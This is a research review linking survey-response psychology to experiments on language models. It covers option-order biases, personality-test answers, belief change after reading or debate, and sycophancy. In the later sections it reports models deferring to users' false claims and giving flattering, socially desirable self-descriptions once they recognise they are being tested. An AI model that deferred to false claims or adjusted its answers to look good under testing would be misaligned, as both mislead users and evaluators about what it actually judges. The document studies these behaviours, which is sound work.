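The two stages are often hard to separate. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed people about 40 minutes of television news with different numbers of stories about the energy crisis. The more energy stories people saw, the more closely their ratings of President Carter's energy policy matched their ratings of his overall performance. They may have thought about energy more often or given the same thoughts more weight, and Tourangeau and Rasinski accept that either could explain the result.

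### Reporting the answer

Once people reach a judgement, they have to fit it to the available answers. Schwarz and Wyer found that an earlier ranking task could change the ratings people gave, but that this effect disappeared when every point on the scale had a label. People may also edit their answers to agree with what they said earlier or to make a better impression.

An experiment can isolate editing by changing only who will hear the answer or what depends on it. McGuire and Millman came close to this in 1965, when they found that people who expect to hear an attack on their beliefs sometimes shift towards the attacker's view before hearing it. McGuire and Millman thought these people were saving face, because someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid looking gullible by seeming to have agreed all along. Later experiments supported this explanation. When the experimenters cancelled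 the message, people returned to their original position, which they would have had little reason to do if they had really changed their minds. When people did not know which side the message would take, they moved towards the middle.

A more ordinary way to give people privacy is to remove the interviewer. Bishop and Hippler found that some, but not all, context effects were smaller when people filled in a questionnaire themselves than when they answered by telephone. They attributed the difference to the slower pace, which gives people more time to think, but this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of pace from that of privacy.

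The interviewer's identity raises a similar difficulty. In 1986, a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who introduced the poll as a study of the attitudes of black Americans. Some respondents may have concealed their approval of Reagan. Zaller and Feldman think it equally possible that the introduction led people to give more weight to race, so that they sincerely judged Reagan differently at that moment. The two polls cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed in both the interviewers and the introduction.

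### Whether people store attitudes or construct them

If people answer from a sample of considerations, they may have no settled opinion for a survey to measure. In 1980, the National Election Studies asked the same Americans twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such issues and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague questions make their answers noisy. Zaller and Feldman offer a third explanation. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations are liberal, and the person answers from one drawn at random. Each answer has an 80% chance of being liberal, and two answers agree 68% of the time (0.8²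 + 0.2²). The answers vary from one interview to the next but keep the same long-run average, as studies with repeated interviews find.

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that even reports of happiness do not reflect a stable inner state, because people form the judgement on the spot from whatever information is accessible. Some of that information is accessible only briefly, but some is nearly always accessible, so the judgement can still be fairly stable.

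The direct evidence for construction is mixed. In Zaller and Feldman's 1987 survey, the thoughts people described just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70 on average, but people may have been justifying those answers. When people described their thoughts before answering, the correlations averaged about 0.40, although Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the gap to coding errors. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990) found that changing how a question framed an issue shifted support on two of four issues.

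Memory research offers some support for the view that people store attitudes. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often recall an earlier judgement instead of building a new one. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* describes interviews that asked about life satisfaction more than once, and information that came up between the questions had only small effects on the final rating. *Many Labs 2* also supports this view. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* notes that evidence of temporary influences does not rule out stable ones, and that life satisfaction ratings are fairly stable over time. Zaller later acknowledged that the original model had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

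The two sides overlap, since belief sampling needs a stable store of considerations to sample from. They disagree mainly about how often people also store the finished answer. The larger and newer studies support a mostly stable judgement of life satisfaction. People more plausibly construct their answers to political questions they seldom think about, since those answers are unstable and order effects are large among people with mixed feelings.

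If context changes only what comes to mind, its effect should fade before a later interview. A researcher could test this directly by interviewing both halves of a split-ballot sample again some weeks later and asking the question on its own. Tourangeau and Rasinski offer only indirect evidence, but it suggests that some effects could last. Milton Rokeach produced long-term changes in attitudes and behaviour by showing people contradictions among their values. People also tend to remember their judgements and reuse them in later ones, so an answer influenced by question order could become a stored opinion.

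### What the stages predict for a language model

Each stage suggests a hypothesis about why a language model might say that sound travels through a vacuum after reading a misleading article or playing a starship captain. These hypotheses are useful even if the model doesn't work through four steps, because they predict different results when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

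The context may change how the model interprets the question. After the captain's instructions, for example, it might think the question is about the film. If so, specifying real physics in the question should restore the correct answer, just as explaining the unfamiliar issue removed the effect of the block. If the model still answers incorrectly, misunderstanding is probably not the cause. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may also have taken the added words as an instruction to stop playing the part.

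Alternatively, the article may change which stored information the model uses. To test this, a researcher could add the same balanced list of facts after the article and after an empty context. If the answers then match, the model had probably been failing to use facts it had stored. If they still differ, retrieval cannot be the whole explanation. Belief sampling also predicts that context will move a model's answers most on questions where its training text supports both sides, and least on settled facts.

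If the context changes the judgement, the model weighs the same facts differently. The difference should then persist when the model is given the balanced list, and it should also appear in tasks that don't ask the question. For instance, if the model now judges that sound crosses a vacuum, it should choose a loudspeaker for the astronauts' warning system. If it states that sound crosses a vacuum but gives the astronauts radios, that counts against a changed judgement.

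The last possibility is that the context changes only the report. If so, the answer should depend on who will read it, and a researcher can test this by having the model answer a private grader instead of the user. The choice between a loudspeaker and radios should stay the same, and so should the score from a probe that tracks truth. The probe needs separate validation, because the "opposite day" exercise showed that a probe can follow the expected answer instead of the true one.

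A survey samples a population, whereas a model is a single respondent, and this difference affects how researchers should design these tests. If 60% of people say yes, most of them may hold firm views, or each of them may be 60% likely to say yes on any given day. If a model says yes in 600 of 1,000 runs with the same context, the researcher has an accurate estimate of one probability but has not learned how opinion varies across models or how this model's answers vary with context.

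A researcher can also restart a model from the same state, which an interviewer cannot do with a person. The same model can therefore answer the questions in both orders, and the researcher can measure the effect directly instead of comparing random halves of a sample. But after a restart, the researcher cannot see whether the effect lasts. The closest substitute for a later interview is to repeat the question further on in the same conversation, after unrelated material, though the article is usually still in the context for the model to draw on.

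## Survey experiments repeated on language models

Most researchers who repeat survey experiments on language models vary a question's format, such as the order of its options or the letters that label them, and ask it without any earlier questions. Swapping two letters adds no information about the issue, so a model with a settled view should give the same answer. An earlier question, however, can raise a relevant consideration or a standard of comparison, so some change in the answer may be reasonable. If a model's answers shift when only the letters change, it is hard to tell how an earlier question affected them.

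### Labels and positions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They asked each question separately, labelled the options A, B and so on, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next token.

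Americans' answers split almost evenly on some survey questions, such as their sex, and very unevenly on others, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both kinds. The researchers traced this to the models' strong preferences for particular answer labels and positions, especially the letter A. To measure the preference for A, they presented the options in many different orders, averaged the probability of "A", and subtracted 1/k, where k is the number of options.

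Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 on a two-option question, whichever option has that letter. Its bias is 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3. If "male" is option A, the model appears to represent a population that is 80% male, or 20% male if the options are reversed. The average over both orders is 50%, which looks realistic but results only from the model ignoring the options.

In the real data, too, models trained only to predict text gave close to uniform answers on every question once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer choices. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Earlier researchers had tried to work out whose opinions models represent best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models usually most resemble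 whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers.

Tjuatja and colleagues also tested models for human-like survey biases in 2023 and concluded, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that the models' biases were generally not human-like. Even models whose answers moved in the same direction as people's were sensitive to changes that make no significant difference to people.

### Format effects in more recent studies

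Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended this work to 62 questions from the World Values Survey, a cross-national study of beliefs and values. They asked nine models each question in its original form and with ten kinds of alteration, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 interviews.

All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, in Llama-3.1-8B. People who hear a question over the telephone also favour the last option, but by only about 2 percentage points on average in Gallup's experiments. Kang cites a larger version of the study, which found the same bias in almost all of its 18 models across 334,800 interviews.

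Larger models' answers generally changed less when the options were reversed. The distribution of answers stayed exactly the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for the largest Llama model, but on none for the smallest Llama. The much smaller Mistral-7B was an exception, at 68%. This measure also favours models that give the same answer every time, and the smaller models' answers varied more. Two sets of 25 varied answers will rarely match exactly, even if the question is the same.

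Rephrasing a whole question usually changed the answers more than replacing a few words with synonyms. Combining a rephrased question with reversed options had the largest effect on eight of the nine models. Removing the "don't know" option made little difference to the larger models, whereas adding a middle option moved their answers towards the centre. Rupprecht and colleagues also told the models that the answer was very important to their research and that the models had better not refuse. This slightly reduced refusals or had no effect in the larger models, but it increased refusals in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

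*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that converting questions to a yes/no format also significantly changed answers across models, tasks and languages. The "forbid" and "allow" experiment showed that people are sensitive to such changes too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and models the same text-classification tasks with varied instructions. Changing the set of labels affected both, but typing errors and a reversed label order affected people less than models.

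Researchers often ask a model to answer as a member of some group, but the order of the answer options can affect its answers more than the group does. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, 2026) had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten kinds of people, including liberals, Germans and women. They reversed the order of the options in half of the runs, then converted all answers to the same scale from 0 to 1. The model's average answer as a liberal was 0.48 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed order. As a conservative, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Across all groups, reversing the options moved the average by about 0.20.

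Changing the order moved the average about five times as far as changing the persona from liberal to conservative. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because liberals score higher on some questions and conservatives on others, and these differences partly cancel in an average over the whole survey. The order effect also appeared in versions of Phi-3 trained on posts from each group's online forum, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the underlying model and suggest that the model's small size may be part of the reason.

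### Earlier questions and answers

In all of these experiments, the model saw one question at a time. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one closer to a real interview, in which the earlier questions and the model's answers stay in the context. They gave seven models a 120-item personality test with statements such as "You love to daydream", which each model rated from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". They ran the test three times under each condition and counted how often an item received the same score in all three runs.

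When the three GPT-3.5-Turbo runs used different wordings of the answer options, their scores agreed on 12% of items without the model's earlier answers in the context and on 70% with them. When the runs used different option orders, including the earlier answers raised agreement from 12% to 59%. Among the exceptions, GPT-4-Turbo became less consistent across different wordings of the instructions when its earlier answers were in the context.

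This consistency may not be a sign of a stable personality, because the earlier answers also work as in-context examples, and Sandhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to them. A model that chose "Moderately Accurate" at the start of every run and kept repeating it would be perfectly consistent, whatever the statements described. The earlier answers also changed the personality that the test measured, most in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Question order mattered little for these two models but significantly affected Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

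Seeing several test items together can shift a model's answers, even when the context contains no earlier answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) split a 100-item personality test into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, open, conscientious and agreeable, and as less neurotic. On a scale from 1 to 5, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The five traits shifted by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large.

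The researchers think that the models recognised the test. Given just five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on a single item as showing it five items together. Randomising the order of the items made little difference, so the shift depended on which items appeared together and hardly at all on their order. A tendency to agree with statements explains at most part of the shift, since reversing the wording of every item only reduced it from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

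*The Personality Trap* (2026) takes these results as evidence that personality tests partly measure a model's tendency to give desirable answers, as well as stable traits. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the single-item answers are the honest ones. GPT-4's scores on single items were all between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the middle of the scale. The model may have given noncommittal answers when it saw a statement with no explanation, and described the helpful assistant it was trained to be when it recognised a personality test.

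The effect was larger in newer and bigger models. When the number of items per batch rose from 1 to 10, scores shifted by 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3, and by 0.29 for the smaller version of Claude 3 and 0.62 for the larger. Format effects mostly shrink with model size, but this effect grew, so better models will not necessarily be less sensitive to context. Most of the models in these experiments are now several generations old. The more recent *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Those scores are flattering, but the experiment did not vary the number of items, so it cannot show how much of this is due to GPT-5 recognising the test.

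### Kang's audit of question order

Kang used a classic survey design, asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 18 pairs of questions in both orders. Ten pairs came from historical polls, three were copies of such pairs with different names, and five were new.

Kang first asked question 1 and recorded the probabilities of the two possible answers. Kang then made two copies of the conversation, wrote a different answer into each as the model's own reply, and asked question 2. If the probability of yes to question 1 is 0.6, and the probability of no to question 2 after that yes is 0.2, the probability of "yes, then no" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Repeating the process with question 2 first gives the probabilities of all four combinations in both orders, including those that the model would almost never produce by itself. For the 13 pairs based on polls, Kang labeled the answer options A and B,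 ran every pair again with the labels swapped, and averaged the results.

The main finding was that the probabilities were saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that they gave almost no information about degree of belief. Kang counted a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs met this definition. For the eight pairs where it was possible, Kang then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. Seven of the eight were still saturated.

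Saturation, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, can hide a real influence or exaggerate a small one. Suppose an earlier question multiplies the odds of a yes by 7.4. A probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.88, which is easy to see, but a probability of 0.999 would rise only to 0.9999. If the model goes from almost always answering yes to almost always answering no, the change looks like a reversal of opinion, even if the cause was a preference for one answer letter.

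Swapping the letters assigned to the answers changed whether the QQ equality held for 4 of the 13 question pairs. Under this equality, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in either order. For one pair from a 1997 poll, the share of differing answers was 56 points lower with question A first under one assignment of letters and 92 points higher under the other. The average, 18 points higher, is far from both results.

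The measurement read the model's probabilities correctly. Almost all the probability went to the two permitted answers, and when Kang sampled actual answers for a few pairs, they matched the recorded probabilities. But the probabilities were too saturated to be suitable for studying degrees of belief. Kang did not establish why, but suggests that training to follow instructions may encourage definite answers, that the model may favor certain answer letters regardless of what they stand for, or that it may have had strong preferences on some questions. The audit covers only one small model, so other models may be less saturated.

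Giving the model a persona does not reliably solve this problem. In Kang's audit, it hardly changed the share of saturated measurements, although it greatly changed some results. For a pair of questions from 1979, the two answers almost always matched when one question came first and almost always differed when the other did. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, personas reduced the spread of answers. Phi-3-mini gave the same answer in all 500 runs on 17 questions when it answered as a liberal, compared with 10 questions when it had no persona.

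### Why passing the QQ test identifies no mechanism

Averaged over the two assignments of letters, five of Kang's 18 pairs satisfied the QQ equality to within 2 percentage points. One of the five did so despite a large order effect. When question A came first, the model said yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. When question B came first, it always said no to both. The two answers matched in both orders, so the pair satisfied the equality exactly, even though the order changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points. The letters also affected this pair's answers. Kang's figures imply that the probability of two yeses with question A first was about 0.68 with one assignment and 0.09 with the other.

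In this pair, the model always gave both questions the same answer, but Kang proved that the equality also holds when a model only sometimes repeats its first answer. Suppose a model would say yes to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.4 when each comes first. If it repeats its first answer half of the time, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first, the two answers differ with probability 0.28 in either order.

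But the proof assumes that the model repeats both answers equally often. If it repeats "yes" 70% of the time but "no" only 30% of the time, the answers differ with probability 0.20 when A comes first and 0.36 when B does, and the equality fails. Failing the equality test rules out the standard quantum model of question order, but passing is compatible with that model, with repetition and with several other processes. Repetition is an especially plausible explanation in language models, which readily continue patterns in their context.

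Kang also looked for contextuality, meaning a dependence on order too strong to explain by the direct influence of one question on the other. To meet this criterion, a pair must violate the equality by more than the combined change in the two questions' yes rates. No pair clearly did. In one typical case, the share of differing answers changed by 73 points between the two orders, but the changes in the yes rates also added up to 73 points.

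### What answers cannot settle

If a model held coherent opinions, its answers to different questions should be related in sensible ways. Williams and colleagues tested this by calculating how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across their ten groups, first for people and then for the model. The patterns of correlations from two halves of the human respondents had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. The pattern from the model with personas had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human one. The versions trained on forum posts came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but their pattern had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also warns that close average agreement with people can hide unrealistic relationships between answers.

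Even a coherent set of answers would not show how the context changed them. When GPT-4 rates itself as more conscientious in a batch of 20 items, it may have interpreted the statements differently, drawn on different information about itself, or adjusted its answers to suit a test. Adding questionnaire items cannot easily separate these explanations, because each new answer is also a self-report and the model may recognise the new items as part of a test. A more informative experiment would give GPT-4 a long, tedious task after either 1 item or 20 and count how many of its own mistakes it corrects.

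## Experiments with arguments, reading material and users' claims

Unlike reordering the options, an argument or a factual claim can give a model a good reason to change its answer. So when a model's answer changes after it reads an article, a researcher has to ask whether the article justified the change as well as whether it caused it.

Much of the research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate. But models also change their answers after reading books that no user has endorsed, so deference to users explains only part of these changes.

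### Debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task, and then asked the question again. In the debate task, two models from different families started with opposing views and tried to persuade each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's view with a single technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model accepted and another refused on safety grounds. In one dilemma, street artists need permits to use amplified sound and projections in a public square. The city cannot review the permits for two weeks, and the artists want to perform without them.

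In the reading task, the model received up to 80,000 words by a political writer such as Edmund Burke or Karl Marx and summarised the parts that best captured the spirit of the text. Nobody tried to persuade it during this task. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same texts and wrote a report. Before and after each task, the model answered questions about 51 policies, including gun control and rent control.

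Geng and colleagues recorded which of two opposing statements the model chose, how strongly it agreed on a scale from 0 to 100, and what it did when it had to act. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose a different statement the second time.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
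| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of the debates, and its views moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side on the agreement scale. Grok 4 switched on 27.2% of the questions, averaged over all 14 texts, half of them conservative and half progressive. It switched on about 34% of the questions after a conservative text and 20% after a progressive one.

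### How many answers would have changed anyway

Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, and Geng and colleagues had no condition in which they simply asked again. If a model chooses the first statement with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% if p is 0.95 and 48% if p is 0.6. Models disagreed on the debate questions, so they probably had only weak preferences on many of them. For the reading task, the statistical tests compared the share of changed answers with zero. That share cannot be negative, so random variation alone could produce a significant result.

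Some of the changes are too large to result from simply asking again. If p stays the same, two answers differ at most half the time, though choosing questions by the models' first answers could raise this limit somewhat. GPT-5 switched in 72.7% of cases after another model argued with facts. Claude 4 Sonnet switched in 24.9% of cases after debate, which is well within what asking again might produce on close questions.

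For the political questions, the share of answers that changed after the research task is a rough upper limit on random variation, because any real effect of the research would only add to that share. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research and 13.5% after reading, so reading probably caused most of the latter changes. For Grok 4, reading probably accounts for at least 16 of the 27 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its answers almost as often after research as after reading, so there is little evidence that the books affected it.

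The clearest shift occurred when Grok 4 read conservative texts, which were a policy plan called Mandate for Leadership and books by Russell Kirk and Roger Scruton. It switched sides on about half of the questions, and its agreement ratings moved by more than 50 points on average. After the progressive texts, it switched on 14% to 28% of the questions, but its average rating moved by 1.2 points at most. The average could have moved so little because real changes in opposite directions cancelled out, or because the switching was random.

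The model's actions are harder to interpret. In some tests, it described what it would do in a role such as city official. In others, it used simulated tools, and a second model judged which side its choice favoured. At a simulated border checkpoint, for example, the first model denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing. The second model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but a model with no view on immigration might well have done the same.

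Reading changed these actions only slightly more often than research did for GPT-5 (10.1% and 9.9%), Claude 4 Sonnet (17.8% and 14.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (25.6% and 23.6%). Much of this may be random variation. Grok 4 is again the exception, because reading four of the conservative texts affected what it did as well as what it said. After it read them, 59% to 70% of its actions changed sides, compared with 10% to 27% after research on the same texts.

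The general outlook of the texts seems to have mattered more than their specific statements about rent control or guns. In a smaller test on ten topics, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after the conservative texts, about as many as before. Grok 4 had also just written a summary in the spirit of each text, so it may have kept answering from the author's point of view, which would be closer to taking on a role than to learning something about policy.

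### Who makes the claim

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used single-sentence claims, which let them vary one feature at a time. They gave multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to four recent models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model answered correctly, they repeated the question with an added sentence in favour of a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

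In one version, the user said "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In others, the user attributed the same answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. The models followed the answer somewhat more often when the user gave it as their own belief than when they attributed it to a friend, and far more often still when they attributed it to a credible source. An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. For most models, it was nearly as persuasive when the user only reported the tool's answer, which the model could not check.

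Shapira and colleagues also told the models that an independent source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. In another test, a user and a source such as a professor each supported a different wrong option. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This suggests that the models did not change their answers mainly to agree with the user.

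Following a user who has no evidence is still a mistake, but the result suggests that the models treat a user's opinion as one more piece of information and give it the wrong weight.

### When a change is warranted

Shapira and colleagues count an update as warranted if the support available when the model made it justified the change, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. They use this standard because a reliable source is sometimes wrong and a careless guess is sometimes right.

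Bayes' rule shows how a source's reliability should affect whether a model adopts its answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and a rival answer 0.05. The odds are 18 to 1 against the rival. A source that is right 90% of the time then names the rival. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would name the rival with probability 0.9 if the rival were right, and with probability 0.1/9 if the model's answer were right. The ratio is 81, so the odds become 81/18, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of the rival, and the model should switch. For a source that is right 50% of the time, the ratio is 9, and for one that is right 20% of the time, it is 2.25. Both ratios are below 18, so in those cases the model should keep its answer.

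If the rival is wrong, a model that follows the 90% source has made a warranted mistake. The calculation also depends on which mistakes the source makes. If the source always picks this tempting option when it errs, the ratio for the 90% source is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the model should not switch.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real user. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard of comparison and do not calculate how far each model should have moved. They say the user's influence is excessive in clear cases, such as a plainly false, unsupported claim. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work that compared models with a Bayesian standard and found that the models moved too far towards users' beliefs.

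Many studies use a simpler measure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some treat a model's first answer as its assessment and count any later change as sycophancy. This ignores how certain the model was at first, although an uncertain model has more reason to change its answer. Counting every change can also inflate the sycophancy rate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but the models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

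### Whether a private answer is different

A model might go along with a user's claim without treating it as true, only because the user will read the answer. This is the reporting explanation from survey research. If it is right, the effect should disappear when the user won't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see their answers and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see them. The user's false claim shifted the models towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

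One possible explanation is that the models ignored the instructions about who would see the answer. To check this, Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive it and gave them a choice between two actions. One earned points only if the user received the response, while the other earned a fixed number of points whoever received it, so in some versions the better choice depended on the audience. The models distinguished between the audiences and took the difference into account when it affected their points.

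This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to suit whoever was reading, but it does not rule out every form of report editing. Training may have taught the models a habit of agreeing with users, which would persist when the user is absent. Both conditions also included an instruction saying that the model's score depended only on being correct. That instruction, which ordinary conversations do not include, may have reduced any tendency to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

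The result also doesn't show that the models came to represent the claim as true. They might have taken the user's sentence as a hint and chosen the answer they thought the grader expected. The models gave only the letter of an option, so the experiment could not show whether they would rely on the claim in another task, as the model did when it used the false baking temperature in code for an oven.

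### Phrasing and the user's history

Tone should make little difference to a model that weighs claims purely as evidence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed false versions of 3,462 facts in 19 ways and put each one before a pair of yes/no questions. For example, a model told that London is the capital of France counted as following the context only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. The results cover 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and include only facts that each model got right without the false claim.

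Some of the differences make sense as responses to evidence. Claims attributed to an authority, such as a reference work, were more persuasive than average, while claims hedged with "might" or attributed to the user's brother were less persuasive. But one of the most persuasive phrasings addressed the model as if it were a small child ("Okay sweetie"), which adds no evidence. Commands to remember the claim and emotional appeals also worked well.

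Asking the model to suppose that London is the capital was also persuasive, but the model probably answered "London" because it interpreted the question as part of the hypothetical, which is reasonable.

*SWAY* (2026) describes other researchers' findings that objections citing a source were the most effective at changing answers, that statements produced more sycophancy than questions, and that speaking in the first person increased it further. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* reports that as a claim is repeated, a model's predictions settle into a stable state that depends on the question, and that for some questions no amount of repetition changes the answer.

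A user can also influence a model without making any claim about the question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, producing an average of about 34,000 tokens of conversation each. The researchers then placed these conversations before ten requests for advice about personal conflicts, taken from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

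With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. The students' conversations raised this by 12 percentage points, but unrelated conversations of the same length raised it by 9, so most of the increase may have come from a long context of any kind. A short profile of the student, drawn from the conversations, raised the rate by 45 points, though the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer may have caused part of that increase. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the three increases were 4, 5 and 16 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' conversations or their profiles.

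The content of the conversations mattered more for politics. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Including the conversations in the context made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer the student's politics from the conversations.

### How reducing deference can reduce useful updating

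In the study by Du and colleagues, larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. Because every claim was false, the experiment cannot show whether the larger models were better at judging claims or just less likely to change their answers. Testing this would require cases where the model is wrong and the claim is right.

Shapira and colleagues ran such a test. Half of the questions were ones the model had answered incorrectly, and for these the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's lower rate with users therefore doesn't by itself show that it is less sycophantic, since it also adopted fewer suggestions from a credible source.

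Sonnet 5's odds of adopting an answer were about 14 times as high when it came from a credible source as when it came from a user. For Opus 5, they were about 1.4 times as high. Sonnet 5 was too ready to believe users, but it distinguished better between weak and strong support. Half of the answers in this test were wrong, so confidence in them would often have been misplaced. This weakens one possible defence of Opus 5, that a model with more confidence in its answers should change them less, whoever disagrees.

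Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions given to the same model, for example telling it to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. These instructions mentioned only users, but they also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. Differences in confidence between models cannot explain this effect, since it occurred within the same model. Across the models and methods tested, the drop in agreement with users was closely correlated with the drop in following credible sources (0.87 for the four recent models and 0.90 for two smaller open ones). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that measures against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

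To see whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first collected 512 examples of each model giving up a correct answer because a user had suggested another one or expressed doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely these responses would be if w were zero, using −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the response, averaged over the examples. They then set the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates to zero, about one in ten million, while leaving in place the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions.

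On new questions with the same phrasings, Llama gave way to the user 57.4% of the time before the change and 37.5% afterwards. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had no effect. Users who offered a reason remained the most persuasive, even though their reasons had almost no content (for example, that the wording ruled out the other choices). Llama's rate of giving way to these users fell from 89.7% to 55.4%.

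The models' response to claims from credible sources also weakened, although none of the examples used to choose the weights contained such a claim. The table shows how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported. The correct claims are for questions the model first got wrong, and the incorrect claims are for questions it first got right.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
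|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from a user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Incorrect, from a user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Incorrect, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

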